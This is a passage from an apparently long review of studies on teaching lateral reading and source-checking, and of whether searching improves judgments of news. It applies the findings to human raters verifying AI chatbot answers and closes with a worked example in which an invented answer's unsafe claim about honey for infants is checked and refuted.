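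Two people separately scored a sample of the answers and agreed closely (a weighted kappa of 0.93). But they could score only what students wrote down, so a student who searched without mentioning it would have looked like one who stayed on the page. The taught students may have been more likely to mention their searches, because they had just spent weeks learning what a good explanation contains. Some people also exaggerate. In a later experiment that tracked whether people left the study page, 13% to 22% of those who said they had used the fact-checkers' techniques had never left it.

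Multiple-choice questions are easier to mark. *Measuring what matters* describes one that asked pupils which of two sources was a better place to start research, a Wikipedia entry with many references or a weak page on a university's website. The wrong options repeated mistakes that earlier pupils had made when answering in their own words. After five lessons, the proportion of pupils choosing the right answer rose from 6% to 59%. The question can show whether pupils still believe that Wikipedia is always unreliable, but not whether they would search without prompting.

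A good test also has to detect people who have merely become suspicious. *When fluency outpaces provenance* recommends this for health information, where indiscriminate distrust could turn people away from sound advice. The Friends of Science task isn't paired with a trustworthy site, though its markers gave no credit to pupils who rejected the site for irrelevant reasons. Brodsky and colleagues did better by including true material that looked false, such as a story about a school district that armed its pupils with rocks.

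### Lessons taught in class

The main trial of the Stanford curriculum took place in Lincoln in spring 2019, in a compulsory government course at the district's six high schools. Wineburg and colleagues compared 271 pupils who received six 50-minute lessons over three months with 228 who followed the usual course.

*A 'Good News' Story* (Sawchuk, 2020) reports that, on a 14-point test, the taught pupils gained about two and a half points and the others just over half a point. *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) reports that the taught pupils doubled their scores but still earned only half of the available points. These accounts are not quite consistent, since a pupil who doubled a score by gaining two and a half points would finish with five out of 14. Sawchuk was describing an earlier analysis with about 40 fewer pupils, which may explain the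 difference.

Summaries of the trial also differ on how the researchers assigned classes. The abstract describes both a "matched/control" design and a "cluster-randomized" analysis, and Andrews calls the trial a randomised experiment. Sawchuk writes that schools with similar pupils were paired and that the researchers randomly chose half of the schools to use the lessons, which suggests that all three descriptions could be right.

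Random assignment is better than letting keen teachers volunteer, but six schools is a very small sample. If the researchers had split the schools into three pairs and tossed a coin to decide which school in each pair got the lessons, the taught school would have come out ahead in all three pairs one time in eight even if the lessons had no effect.

The test also covered more than lateral reading. One task asked why an article about small businesses by the head of eBay might not be trustworthy, and pupils could work out the answer from the byline. The task that most directly required lateral reading was about a climate website with fossil fuel backers. Sawchuk also mentions preliminary evidence that Black pupils and pupils who did not speak English at home improved less than their classmates. If so, developers could not assume the lessons would work equally well for raters whose first language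 is not English.

In Brodsky and colleagues' trial, four instructors at an open-admission university in the north-eastern United States each taught the same civics course both with and without the lessons. The sections with the lessons had 136 students, and the others had 94. Students who received the lessons had three class sessions of instruction, three of practice, and three homework assignments. Because every instructor taught both versions, one gifted teacher could not account for the difference between the groups. However, the researchers did not assign individual students at random.

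The average score of students taught the method rose from 1.21 to 2.22 on the four-point scale, while the other students' average fell from 1.22 to 1.15. The final gap was about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a few weeks' teaching. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which gave three points out of four to students who searched but still reached the wrong conclusion.

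Full marks were much rarer. The taught students earned them on an average of 1.07 of the four problems, and the untaught students on almost none. About 44% of taught students read laterally and judged correctly on a sensational news story, but only 14% did so on a campaign group's tweet or a mining association's video. The tweet and video called for a more qualified judgment, because their sources had an obvious interest but the content was not simply false. Persuasive AI answers may often call for the same kind of judgment.

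Studies of younger pupils also report gains. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, by Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, covers 2,278 middle and high school pupils who took a course called CTRL-F, and compares 316 of them with 287 pupils who had the same teachers but didn't take the course. NARST's *Science Education for the Internet Age* describes science lessons in which pupils looked for conflicts of interest, relevant expertise and agreement with the scientific consensus, the last of which is partly a check of the claim itself. The pupils became significantly better at telling credible scientific institutions from misleading ones.

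### Lessons without a teacher

A developer with thousands of raters in different countries would probably want a course that needs no classroom. Breakstone and colleagues tested one with 87 students in an online nutrition course during the summer of 2020. The students completed four modules of about an hour each, one a week, in their own time. Their average score rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13.

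The modules used examples about food, while the test used social and political websites, so students were able to apply the method to a new subject. But the kind of problem was the same, because the council in the lesson and the climate groups in the test were all respectable-looking organisations with industry funding.

Breakstone and colleagues had no untaught group, so practice with the test or ordinary learning at college could explain some of the gain. *An exploratory analysis of how civic online reasoning develops during college* found that students at a large public university became better at judging online sources over three years. But that is much longer than a summer course, and the untaught students in Brodsky and colleagues' trial did not improve in seven weeks. Ordinary learning therefore probably explains little of the gain.

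A much larger group took a shorter course at Georgia State University. Digital Inquiry Group's *College students are bombarded by misinformation* describes six modules, 150 minutes in total, that the university added to an American government course. Over one academic year, 3,488 students took the test at the beginning and end of a semester, and their scores improved by 18%. This figure compares students with their own earlier scores, and it is unclear from the account whether it means percentage points. Instructors only had to list the modules on the course schedule, so the university could teach thousands of students at very little extra cost.

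Older people can learn from an online course too. The review *Effectiveness of Interventions for Addressing Digital Exclusion in Older Adults* summarises a trial by Moore and Hancock (2022) with 381 Americans aged 60 or over. The 143 who took a self-directed course called MediaWise for Seniors raised their accuracy in telling true headlines from false ones from 64% to 85%. Accuracy among the 238 who did not take it rose from 55% to 57%.

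The two groups started nine points apart, so they may have differed in other ways, such as interest in the subject. Still, the comparison group hardly changed, and 85% is high accuracy on a test that includes both true and false headlines.

### A tip and a cash bonus

Teaching can be as brief as a few lines of advice. In *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022) tested such advice with 5,387 adults in the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific. Each person judged whether the claims in one Facebook-style post were scientifically valid, and could leave the page to research it. Some first saw a pop-up recommending lateral reading and click restraint. Others could double their 70p fee by judging the post correctly.

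In the first experiment, which included familiar sources such as BBC News, 78.2% of people judged correctly without help, 78.1% with the pop-up and 80.1% with the bonus. The second experiment used only sources that most people did not know, and added a group who received both the pop-up and the bonus.

| Second experiment | Judged correctly | Median time on the post |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 64.6% | 33 seconds |
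| Pop-up | 66.2% | 34 seconds |
| Bonus | 71.2% | 48 seconds |
| Pop-up and bonus | 72.9% | 58 seconds |

The pop-up increased the use of lateral reading and click restraint more than the bonus did, but the bonus improved accuracy more. On its own, the pop-up had no significant effect on the proportion of correct judgments in either experiment. It slightly improved a finer measure of accuracy in the second experiment, but that result was only borderline significant once the analysis accounted for differences between posts.

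People who used both techniques were more accurate than those who did not, but they had chosen to use them and may have been more careful anyway. Most people did not use both. In the first experiment, only 20% of people who saw the pop-up and then a post from an unknown source reported using both techniques, and 6.7% did when the post came from a trusted source.

Panizza and colleagues suggest that the pop-up may have been too brief to teach anyone the method. People spent a median of 11 seconds on it. Their median time on the post was then only a second longer than without the pop-up, so most of them probably did nothing differently.

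A longer briefing on a different subject also had little effect. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* reports an experiment in which 749 American adults on Prolific were randomly assigned to one of five conditions, ranging from no briefing to a full briefing on the tactics that false claims commonly use. The full briefing did not significantly improve participants' average ability to tell true claims from false ones. When explaining their judgments of false claims, people who had received it named one of the tactics only 4.1% of the time, compared with 1.3% for people who had received no briefing.

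This briefing covered the content of claims, not how to look up sources, so its failure is not direct evidence against lateral reading. Still, the results of the briefing and the pop-up together suggest that developers should not expect much from adding a page to the rating instructions. The successful courses all gave people hours of practice.

### People who still stay on the page

Many people do not apply what they learned, even after a full course. The figures below come from different tests, so they are only roughly comparable.

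| Study | What the researchers counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakstone and colleagues, 4 hours | Students who read laterally on a climate website task | 3% | 77% |
| Same students | Those who also rightly questioned the site | 2% | 41% |
| *Measuring what matters*, 5 hours | Ninth-grade pupils who tried to read laterally on the same kind of task | 7% | 61% |
| Brodsky and colleagues, 6 classes and homework | Students who read laterally and judged correctly on at least one of four problems | 6% | 61% |
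| Moore and Hancock, self-directed | Chance that an older adult researched a headline before judging it | 4% | 71% |

Hardly anyone read laterally before the lessons, so the gains are much too large to be due to chance. But between about a quarter and two-fifths of the students still did not read laterally afterward or, in Brodsky and colleagues' study, never did so with a correct result. The students also knew they were being assessed on how they judged sources, and they might well search less when they aren't being tested.

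Some students may not have understood the method, while others may not have bothered to use it. Brodsky and colleagues found that general knowledge about the media did not predict whether a student succeeded at least once. Students who attempted more of the homework did better, which could mean that practice helps or that diligent students work harder at everything. Results also varied by instructor, even though all four instructors had received the same training and followed the same script.

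Lack of effort seems likely to explain many of the failures. The students took the test as homework and received full credit for completing it, however poor their answers. Panizza and colleagues' bonus raised accuracy without teaching people anything, so at least some people can judge better than they usually bother to.

Many students made the effort to search and still came to the wrong conclusion. In Breakstone and colleagues' study, 31 of the 67 students who read laterally either decided that the climate website was credible or rejected it for an irrelevant reason. *Measuring what matters* describes pupils who discovered that ExxonMobil had funded such a site and took the support of a large company as a sign of quality. They had found the information a fact-checker would look for, but they did not see that an oil company has an interest in what people believe about climate change.

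### From students to paid raters

No published trial seems to have taught lateral reading to working adults as part of their job. The closest evidence comes from assessors who judge material for researchers. *In Crowd Veritas* cites earlier studies in which training made assessors more accurate and less prone to bias, but it does not say that the training involved fact-checkers' methods.

Age is probably not much of an obstacle. Most of the people who took a full course were between 14 and 24, but Moore and Hancock's older volunteers learned at least as readily. Panizza and colleagues' participants were a closer match to raters than any class of students, since their average age was 36 and they came from the same platform as the raters in Jain and colleagues' study. However, they received only a pop-up, so no one has yet tried a full course on people like them.

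Raters make an effort for a different reason from students, who get credit for finishing a module. Raters earn a living from the work and can lose it. But a fee alone does not reward accuracy. Everyone in Panizza and colleagues' experiments received one, and accuracy rose only when part of the money depended on the right answer. Raters who are paid the same however carefully they check have a reason to search as little as possible, or even to have AI do the rating. OpenAI dismissed contractors for doing this.

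Paying for accuracy can be expensive. In the second experiment, the bonus cost an average of about 50p per person and raised the share of correct judgments by 6.6 percentage points, which works out to about £7.50 for each additional correct judgment. Paying for accuracy also requires somebody to know the right answer. A developer could reduce both problems by mixing a few items with known answers into the ordinary work and paying the bonus only on those, as long as raters could not tell which they were.

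Training time should be a smaller obstacle. The Lincoln pupils' lessons took five hours, enough time for a rater to judge about 125 sentences at the pace of Jain and colleagues' participants. That is a small share of the work for someone who rates for several months, but the lessons could take longer than the job for someone who completes a single batch and leaves. Training 10,000 raters would take 50,000 paid hours, so a developer would have a strong reason to train people who are likely to stay.

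The time available for each judgment is a tighter limit. At that pace, a rater has several times longer per sentence than Panizza and colleagues' participants typically chose to spend on a post, but has to keep up the effort for a whole working day, which none of the students had to do.

Raters, however, could get far more practice than any of the students. The Lincoln pupils had six lessons, and the college students evaluated at most a few dozen sources, about as many judgments as a rater makes in an afternoon. But practice improves a skill only if people find out when they were wrong, and in ordinary rating work there may be nobody to tell them. Items with known answers could also provide that feedback, especially if raters could then watch an expert check the same item, as Breakstone and colleagues' students did.

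## Whether better searching leads to better verdicts

Some students who learned to read laterally still misjudged the website they were evaluating, so a course can change how people search without improving their verdicts to the same degree. The best available estimate of this difference comes from *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025), a meta-analysis that pools 64 controlled studies with 17,120 participants.

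All the studies taught people to judge a text by its source, but only 14 taught lateral reading. Another 23 taught "sourcing", or asking who wrote a document, when and for what purpose. Twenty taught people to compare and combine several documents, and seven taught them to read as historians do. Nearly all the studies took place in schools and universities. Fendt and colleagues left out studies that taught only how to check claims, so their results have little bearing on that part of a rater's work.

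### Verdicts improve less than searches

The average effect across all the studies was a Hedges' g of 0.42. Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.42 means the average trained person would score higher than about 66% of untrained people. The size of the effect depended on what the researchers measured.

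| Skill | Example of a test | Hedges' g | Average trained person's percentile among the untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about sources | List ways to check an imaginary online claim | 0.52 | 70th |
| Search behaviour | Find out where and when a pictured event happened | 0.51 | 69th |
| Reasoning | Write an essay weighing two conflicting sources | 0.42 | 66th |
| Credibility judgment | Rate three credible and three untrustworthy sources | 0.29 | 61st |

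The gap between training's effects on search behaviour and on credibility judgment is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.044), although Fendt and colleagues describe the effects across skills as comparable. Raters deliver verdicts, so the effect on credibility judgment, 0.29 standard deviations, is the most relevant to them. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen trained person would judge better than a randomly chosen untrained one about 58% of the time. If untrained raters judged 70 answers in 100 correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 10, training would raise the average to about 73.

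These figures combine all four kinds of course, and there is no separate figure for the effect of lateral reading on verdicts. Different studies also measured different skills, which may account for part of the gap. But it makes sense that verdicts would improve less, because people tested on searching do exactly what they have practised, whereas reaching a verdict also requires them to understand what they find. For example, the pupils who took ExxonMobil's funding as a sign of quality had searched well enough to find it but misunderstood what it meant.

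### How far lateral reading is ahead

Lateral reading had the largest average effect of the four approaches, at 0.55, or about the 71st percentile. Historical thinking averaged 0.42, sourcing 0.41 and work with multiple documents 0.35. Fendt and colleagues conclude that lateral reading is more effective than the others, but their evidence for this is weak.

Lateral reading was ahead of the other three approaches together by 0.18, with a p-value of 0.093. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about nine times in 100. Most psychologists require fewer than five, but Fendt and colleagues set the limit at ten to reduce the risk of missing real effects, which is reasonable but lenient. When they compared lateral reading with each approach separately, it was significantly ahead only of the multiple-documents approach, and only by the same lenient standard.

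Other features of the courses could explain the lead. Courses that let people search the open internet also averaged 0.55, compared with 0.38 for courses without digital technology. Lateral reading is hard to teach without the internet, and the analysis treated each feature separately, so it can't show which one made the difference.

Scoring may also have contributed to the reported gains. Fendt and colleagues criticise some studies for combining whether people used a strategy and whether their verdict was correct into a single score. Under some of these schemes, a person who reached the right conclusion without using the strategy got the lowest possible mark. Their example is Brodsky and colleagues' Canadian trial, which taught lateral reading. Scoring a course this way makes it appear to improve judgment more than it does.

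Effects also vary widely around the average from study to study. The 95% prediction interval for lateral reading, the range where the effect in a similar new study would usually fall, runs from −0.34 to 1.44. If effects follow a bell curve, about one new course in ten would leave people worse off than no course. A developer would therefore need to test its own course on its own raters rather than assume it would perform like the average.

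Courses without a human trainer had an average effect of 0.46, almost the same as courses taught to groups of ordinary class size (0.45), which is encouraging for a developer with thousands of raters. Very small groups did much better, at 0.94, but that figure comes from only three effects.

### The results that may be missing

Researchers are more likely to submit a study for publication when they have found an effect. If unsuccessful courses go unreported, the average effect of the published ones will be too high. Fendt and colleagues think this is unlikely to have distorted their results much, mainly because effects were not systematically larger in small studies than in large ones. A small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, so when unsuccessful results go unpublished, the small studies that remain tend to show large effects. One correction method lowered the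 overall estimate from 0.42 to 0.36, and another left it unchanged.

They also ran a z-curve analysis and counted it among the tests that found no sign of bias, but the result does suggest bias as the method's inventors interpret such results. Bartoš and Schimmack (2022), in *Z-curve 2.0*, explain the idea with an invented example. Researchers run 200 tests and get 105 significant results, a rate of 52.5%. If they leave 50 of the nonsignificant results unreported, 105 of the remaining 150 are significant, and the rate appears to be 70%. The gap between the two rates shows how much selection occurred.

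Nobody knows how many tests researchers ran, so the method estimates the true rate from the significant results alone. Large studies of real effects usually produce results well past the significance threshold, while weak studies that happen to reach significance tend to land just past it. A cluster of results just past the threshold therefore suggests that many similar tests failed.

In Fendt and colleagues' collection, 51% of the reported effects were significant, but the z-curve estimate was that only 16% of all tests, including unreported ones, were significant. Taken literally, this would mean more than 200 unreported nonsignificant results for every 100 reported effects. Even at the top of the estimate's margin of error, 32%, there would be about 60. These could come from unpublished studies, or from published studies in which researchers measured several outcomes and reported only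 the ones that improved.

The 16% estimate is rough. Bartoš and Schimmack found typical errors of about 12 percentage points in sets of 100 significant results, and Fendt and colleagues' analysis used 99 effects. Many of these effects also came from the same studies, so the real uncertainty is larger. But the gap here is 35 points. The main reason for thinking that bias is unlikely comes from comparing small and large studies, and Bartoš and Schimmack warn that such comparisons are unreliable when effects vary widely, as they do in this collection.

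The courses probably do have some effect. According to the z-curve analysis, 69% of the significant results would recur if researchers repeated the studies exactly, though similar predictions for social psychology were too high. The average effect also rose to 0.54 in the studies that allowed a correction for differences between the groups before the lessons. Still, selective reporting has most likely made the published averages, including the 0.29 for verdicts, somewhat too high.

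### Searches that made false news more believable

In the meta-analysis, teaching people to search improved their verdicts a little. Aslett and colleagues (*Nature*, December 2023) found that simply asking people to search could make their verdicts worse. They ran five experiments on ordinary Americans between late 2019 and late 2021. Participants read popular news articles, usually within two or three days of publication, and decided whether the central claim was true, was false or misleading, or could not be determined. The researchers treated the most common verdict among their panel of fact-checkers as the right answer.

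In two of the experiments, the researchers asked one group to search online and compared it with another group that they didn't ask to search. In the other three, the same people judged an article, searched, and judged it again.

| Experiment | Comparison | Change in false articles rated true | Change in true articles rated true |
|---|---|---|---|
| New articles | Separate groups | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
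| New articles | Before and after searching | +7.1 points | +2.1 points (not significant) |
| The same articles, three to six months later | Before and after searching | +6.6 points | +4.7 points |
| New articles about COVID-19 | Before and after searching | +6.7 points | +3.0 points (not significant) |
| New articles, with Google searches recorded | Separate groups | +10.7 points | +15 points |

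Searching increased belief in false articles in every experiment. In the first, the share of judgments that accepted a false article rose from roughly 30% to 36%. In the first before-and-after experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly rejected a false article changed their verdict to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly accepted one changed theirs to false.

The search also tended to make people believe true articles, so it made them readier to accept whatever they had read rather than more sceptical. Whether this improves accuracy depends on how many articles are false. A verdict counts as correct here if the person accepts a true article or declines to accept a false one. If three articles in four were true, searching would have raised accuracy by about four points in the first experiment and nearly nine in the last, but left it unchanged in the first before-and-after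 experiment. However, for an overseer whose main concern is catching persuasive errors, accepting more of them is a serious drawback.

Some weaknesses in the experiments make the size of the effect uncertain. The before-and-after experiments had no group that judged an article twice without searching, so part of the change could have come from being asked again. In the experiment that recorded Google searches, 62% of the people assigned to search dropped out, compared with 20% of the others, probably because the browser extension was awkward to use. The effect was also weaker for articles that the fact-checkers agreed were false. When the researchers counted only articles whose verdict would have stayed the same if one fact-checker had switched sides, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer significant in two of four experiments. Some participants who were counted as wrong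 for accepting an article may therefore have had a defensible view of a doubtful case.

### Data voids

Aslett and colleagues think many participants encountered data voids, which are topics or phrases for which a search engine has little reliable information, so unreliable pages fill the results. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in 2018 for obscure searches that return few or no results, according to Nieman Lab's *Asking people to “do the research” on fake news stories* (2024).

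False stories are especially likely to lead people into such voids because they often use phrases that no reputable outlet would use. Unreliable sites also copy the stories from one another, so a search seems to turn up independent confirmation. Some publishers deliberately repeat distinctive phrases and encourage readers to search for them. Fact-checkers never examine most false stories and may take days or weeks to publish verdicts on the rest. But delay can't be the whole explanation, because searching was still harmful three to six months after publication.

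The recorded Google searches fit this account. Aslett and colleagues rated the results using scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists assess the reliability of news sites. Of the people who searched for information about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site in their results, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one.

One false article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by pandemic restrictions. Of the participants' searches that included "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that used "famine" without "engineered".

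About 9% of all searches about false articles repeated the article's headline or web address. Of these, 77% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to search this way. A short lesson could presumably stop this, but the benefit would be limited because, by these figures, such searches made up only about a quarter of all those that returned an unreliable site. Many of the rest may have included a telling phrase such as "engineered famine", a subtler mistake that is harder to teach people to avoid.

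Searching increased belief in false articles among people who got at least a tenth of their results from unreliable sites. People who saw only very reliable results were neither better nor worse at rejecting false articles than people who had not searched. Reliable results seem to have protected them from being misled further without helping them see that the article was wrong. However, the researchers did not assign people to good or bad results, so those who got good ones may have differed in other ways.

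### Told to search, but not taught how

Defenders of lateral reading can reply that these participants never learned the method. In *Education Week* (2023), two months before the *Nature* study appeared, Wineburg wrote that students do not read laterally on their own but can learn to. Nieman Lab likewise concluded from the experiments that what matters is "searching well".

Aslett and colleagues' instructions support this reply. They asked people to find evidence about the article's central claim from another source, using keywords in a search engine or on a site they trusted. People were to use the best evidence they could find, which could come from "any source, even one you don't trust" if no trusted source had any. The main instructions asked people to check the claim but not to find out who had published the article, whereas Checker A began with the organisation behind the minimum wage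 site. Someone in a data void who follows the researchers' advice could easily end up relying on a site that had copied the original story.

A source check can also succeed where a claim check fails. A reader may find no reliable page about an "engineered famine" but plenty of information about the website that published the story. Wineburg's example in *Education Week* is ILSI. Readers would never learn from the organisation's own website that the confectionery company Mars had left it to avoid "advocacy-led studies". Other sites reported this, and a reader could find those reports by searching for the organisation's name, whatever claim it was making.

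The reply has limits. In a further experiment, Aslett and colleagues changed the wording of the instructions and found similar effects, so the result does not depend on one particular wording. People who searched without any encouragement were also more likely to believe false articles, although people who choose to search may differ from those who don't. The researchers accept that courses such as Civic Online Reasoning provide much more guidance than they did, and they call for further tests of lateral reading. But they point out that companies and public bodies often advise people to search without telling them how. Rating instructions that tell people to "research the claim online" would be much the same.

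An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning people to three groups. One group would judge new articles without searching, one would only be told to search, and one would first take a proper course in lateral reading. The researchers would record the searches and use true and false articles from both good and bad sources. If the trained group found better information and judged more accurately, the problem in the *Nature* study would have been a lack of teaching. If they found better information but judged no better, their difficulty would be interpreting the evidence, and more lessons in searching would not solve it. If even trained people got the same poor search results, data voids would be a problem with the search engine that users could do little about.

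*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports the trial most similar to this experiment, with 2,666 adults in Germany. The researchers taught some participants to read laterally to tell trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones, and others to search for evidence about specific claims. Both methods improved discernment slightly, though not all of the improvements were statistically distinguishable from zero. This suggests that people who have been taught to search can avoid the harm that Aslett and colleagues found, but the two studies used different people and material, so they can only be compared loosely.

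Other research on searching without instruction has had mixed results. *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* describes preregistered experiments, whose plans were published in advance. Encouraging people to search increased belief in both false and true news. Showing them who had published an article, or the full article instead of just the headline and opening, made them better at telling the two apart. The benefit of knowing the publisher supports source checks, at least when people are given the information.

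*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports the opposite effect. After searching online, 104 participants lowered their average credibility rating of misleading videos about the pandemic from 2.2 to 1.9. They had not found the videos very credible to begin with, and the result covers only misleading videos, so it can't show whether searching made people more discerning or more suspicious of everything. It does show that searching without training is not always harmful. Searching made people's verdicts worse in Aslett and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment, which was also about a heavily reported subject, so plentiful reliable information may not explain why the results differ.

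### How long the training lasts and how far it carries

Very little is known about how long the benefits last. Fendt and colleagues could name only three studies that had retested people after a delay. Most researchers test people soon after the lessons end, which may make short courses in particular look more effective than they are. In the meta-analysis, passively watching a video or reading a prompt had an average effect of 0.37, not much below the 0.46 for courses of several sessions. Fendt and colleagues suggest that this may be because researchers often tested these brief lessons immediately and under controlled conditions.

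At the German trial's two-week follow-up, discernment had improved in all the groups, so the teaching can't account for all of the improvement. Participants may have improved with practice, or the second set of questions may have been easier.

Lasting effects matter most for people who rarely use a skill. Raters would use theirs every day, so they would be more likely to stop bothering with it than to forget it. A developer could measure this by comparing raters' work in the first week after training with their work some months later. The studies pooled by Fendt and colleagues give no basis for predicting the result.

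The evidence on transfer is also thin, although Breakstone and colleagues' nutrition students managed to apply the method to political websites. Fendt and colleagues list as a question for future research whether people use the method in everyday life, when nobody is testing them. They also say that researchers have yet to test Wineburg and colleagues' view that lateral reading requires hardly any knowledge of the subject.

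*Moving Beyond Willpower* (2026), an article on media literacy teaching by librarians, accepts that lateral reading can be effective but argues that it depends too much on willpower. People have to interrupt what they are doing and overcome their habits, biases and attachment to the person they are listening to. This objection applies less to raters, whose job is to stop and check. But a rater near the end of a long shift still needs some willpower to open another tab, particularly if the answer already looks right.

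Fendt and colleagues suggest that courses could teach people when to use each method as well as how, including when they can ignore the content and go by the source, and when the content is the better guide. This seems especially useful for raters, who would need that judgment more often than students because nobody has selected the material they rate to suit a particular lesson.

### Discernment or suspicion

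It is unclear from the published averages whether courses make people more discerning or merely more suspicious. Fendt and colleagues did not compare studies that included trustworthy sources in their tests with those that did not, so courses that taught only distrust could have helped raise the average.

Studies that used both good and bad material are more informative, and their results are mildly encouraging. Discernment improved slightly in the German trial and much more in Moore and Hancock's study of older adults. McGrew (2023) reviewed lateral reading courses and concluded that they can help people recognise credible information as well as misinformation, but that much more work is needed. She helped develop the method, so her view is well informed but not independent.

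Even a good source check can lead to false rejections if people treat it as the final verdict. Aslett and colleagues took three-fifths of their articles from sites with a reputation for poor quality, which would be 93 articles in one set of 155. The fact-checkers judged 37 of the 155 false or misleading and could not decide on another 16. Even if all 53 came from the poor-quality sites, at least 40 articles from those sites were true. A reader who rejected everything from those sites would have caught at most 37 false or misleading articles and rejected at least 40 true ones.

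In the same experiments, searching helped most with these true articles from poor sources, raising the share that people accepted by between 8 and 23 percentage points. The researchers suspect this was usually because other outlets had reported the same thing. A rater who finds that a source is unreliable therefore has a good reason to look for better coverage, the next step of SIFT, before rejecting what the source says.

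## Checking an AI answer that has no author to look up

Readers can check the reputation of a website's owner, but a chatbot's answer has no author to look up. Finding out which company made the model shows, at most, how reliable the model is in general. If it answers 90 questions in 100 correctly, its reputation is the same for all 100 answers, so it can't help a rater find the ten that are wrong. By contrast, when Checker C looked up the American College of Pediatricians, he learned that it had a political aim, which explained what its article on bullying left out.

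A source check on the answer itself therefore achieves very little, so raters have to rely mainly on claim checks. They can still do source checks on the pages the answer cites and any others they find while searching.

Mike Caulfield, who devised SIFT, now recommends starting with the claim for nearly everything people see online. In his 2026 draft, *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)*, he compares checking the source of a typical post to questioning a mailman about a flyer he delivered. The mailman's knowledge of the subject is irrelevant because he only carried the flyer. Caulfield's team studied Twitter posts about the October 7 attack on Israel in 2023. Over three days, posts from the six most popular news organisations had 112 million views, while posts from seven accounts with no traditional website had 1.6 billion. Most of those accounts' posts gave no source. Unlike these posts, a chatbot's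 answer doesn't even have a person behind it.

### Which of the fact-checkers' habits still work

Taking bearings doesn't work in its original form, because it depends on finding out who produced the text. A rater can instead start by asking what kind of claim the AI is making. Colson and Ballard (2026), in *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education*, propose four questions for this: whether the claim is true, whether the cited source supports it, whether it is current and applies locally, and whether it suits a particular patient. These questions require different evidence. For example, a reference work can confirm a drug's usual dose but can't establish whether a patient should take it.

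Fact-checkers leave a text to check its claims elsewhere, and the same method works for AI answers. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a supporting experiment in which 560 American adults, none of whom received training, each saw nine AI answers to general questions. Three answers were correct, and the researchers had told the models to include minor errors in three and major errors in the other three. Some participants saw only the answers, others also saw the top three Google results, and a third group searched for themselves.

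| Average accuracy rating, from 1 to 5 | Answer only | Google results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Answers with minor errors | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Answers with major errors | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

People who searched for themselves rated wrong answers lower and correct answers higher, so searching made them more discerning, not just more suspicious. The gap in ratings between correct answers and those with minor errors more than doubled, from 0.32 to 0.74. But on average, they still rated answers with minor errors above the midpoint of the scale.

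The conditions were also unusually favourable. About 91% of the search results contained at least one correct answer, and the search box already held a suitable query, which participants could change. Many of Aslett and colleagues' participants probably encountered data voids, which may be why searching misled them instead.

Click restraint needs some changes. Google now places an AI summary among its search results, so a rater has to skip the summary as well as the weaker links. Restraint also helps with the answer's own citations. A rater with two minutes should open the citation for the most important claim, not simply the first one.

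Knowledge of sources is still useful when there are sources to judge, but a rater checking an uncited sentence has to search for some first. The rater also needs to know which kind of source can settle which kind of claim. Colson and Ballard would check a recommendation against the issuing organisation's current guideline, and a statement about a study against the study itself.

### A worked example

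The following answer about children's coughs is invented, and so are its two sources, but the danger in it is real.

> Most coughs in young children come from viruses and clear up within three weeks (source: a children's hospital's advice page). People have treated coughs with honey since ancient times, and a teaspoon at bedtime can reduce coughing at night. Honey is safe for babies from the age of six months (source: a review of clinical trials).

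The rater first splits the answer into claims. Colson and Ballard's rule is to divide a sentence wherever one part could be supported and another unsupported. The sentence about ancient times and bedtime therefore contains two claims. Details that limit a claim, such as "from the age of six months", should stay attached to it because they often determine whether it is true. (The first sentence could be split further, into the cause of coughs and how long they last, but the hospital's page would probably cover both.)

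Next, the rater ranks the claims by how much harm an error could do.

| Claim, in order of importance | Source cited | Harm if wrong | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honey is safe from six months | Review of trials | A baby could become seriously ill | False, and the review does not support it |
| Most coughs are viral and clear up within three weeks | Hospital page | A parent could wait too long to see a doctor | Supported |
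| A teaspoon at bedtime reduces coughing | None | A child gets a remedy that does little | Supported by the review, for children over one |
| People have used honey since ancient times | None | Hardly any | Not checked |

The rater then searches for evidence about the safety claim without repeating the answer's wording. Searching for "honey is safe from six months" would favour pages that make the same claim, much as searching for "engineered famine" did in Aslett and colleagues' experiments. A neutral query such as "what age can babies have honey" leads to the standard medical advice not to give babies honey before their first birthday. Honey can contain bacterial spores that cause infant botulism, a rare but serious illness.

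The rater also opens the cited review. It is real, so a rater who checked only that it existed would have accepted the citation. The rater searches the page for "months", as Checker A searched for the institute's name, and finds that every child in the trials was at least a year old. The review therefore provides no evidence about younger babies. It does show that honey at bedtime reduced coughing in older children, which supports a claim the answer made without a source.

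Colson and Ballard distinguish between a source that contradicts a claim and one that doesn't address it. From the review alone, the rater could only have marked the safety claim as unsupported, but the medical advice shows that the claim is wrong. Similarly, a page that won't open doesn't prove that the model invented the source.

When to stop depends on the verdict required. A rater who has to accept or reject the whole answer can stop after the safety claim, because one dangerous error is enough to reject it. A rater marking each sentence has to continue, but at the pace of Jain and colleagues' participants would have only about ten minutes for all four claims. The rater can reasonably stop checking a single claim once a current authority addresses it directly and nothing else the rater has found conflicts with it. If time runs out first, the rater should mark the claim unsupported or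 pass it to an expert rather than judge it by how convincing it sounds.

Separating the claims also guards against a halo effect. A rater who has confirmed the hospital citation may also find the review and the unsourced sentences trustworthy.

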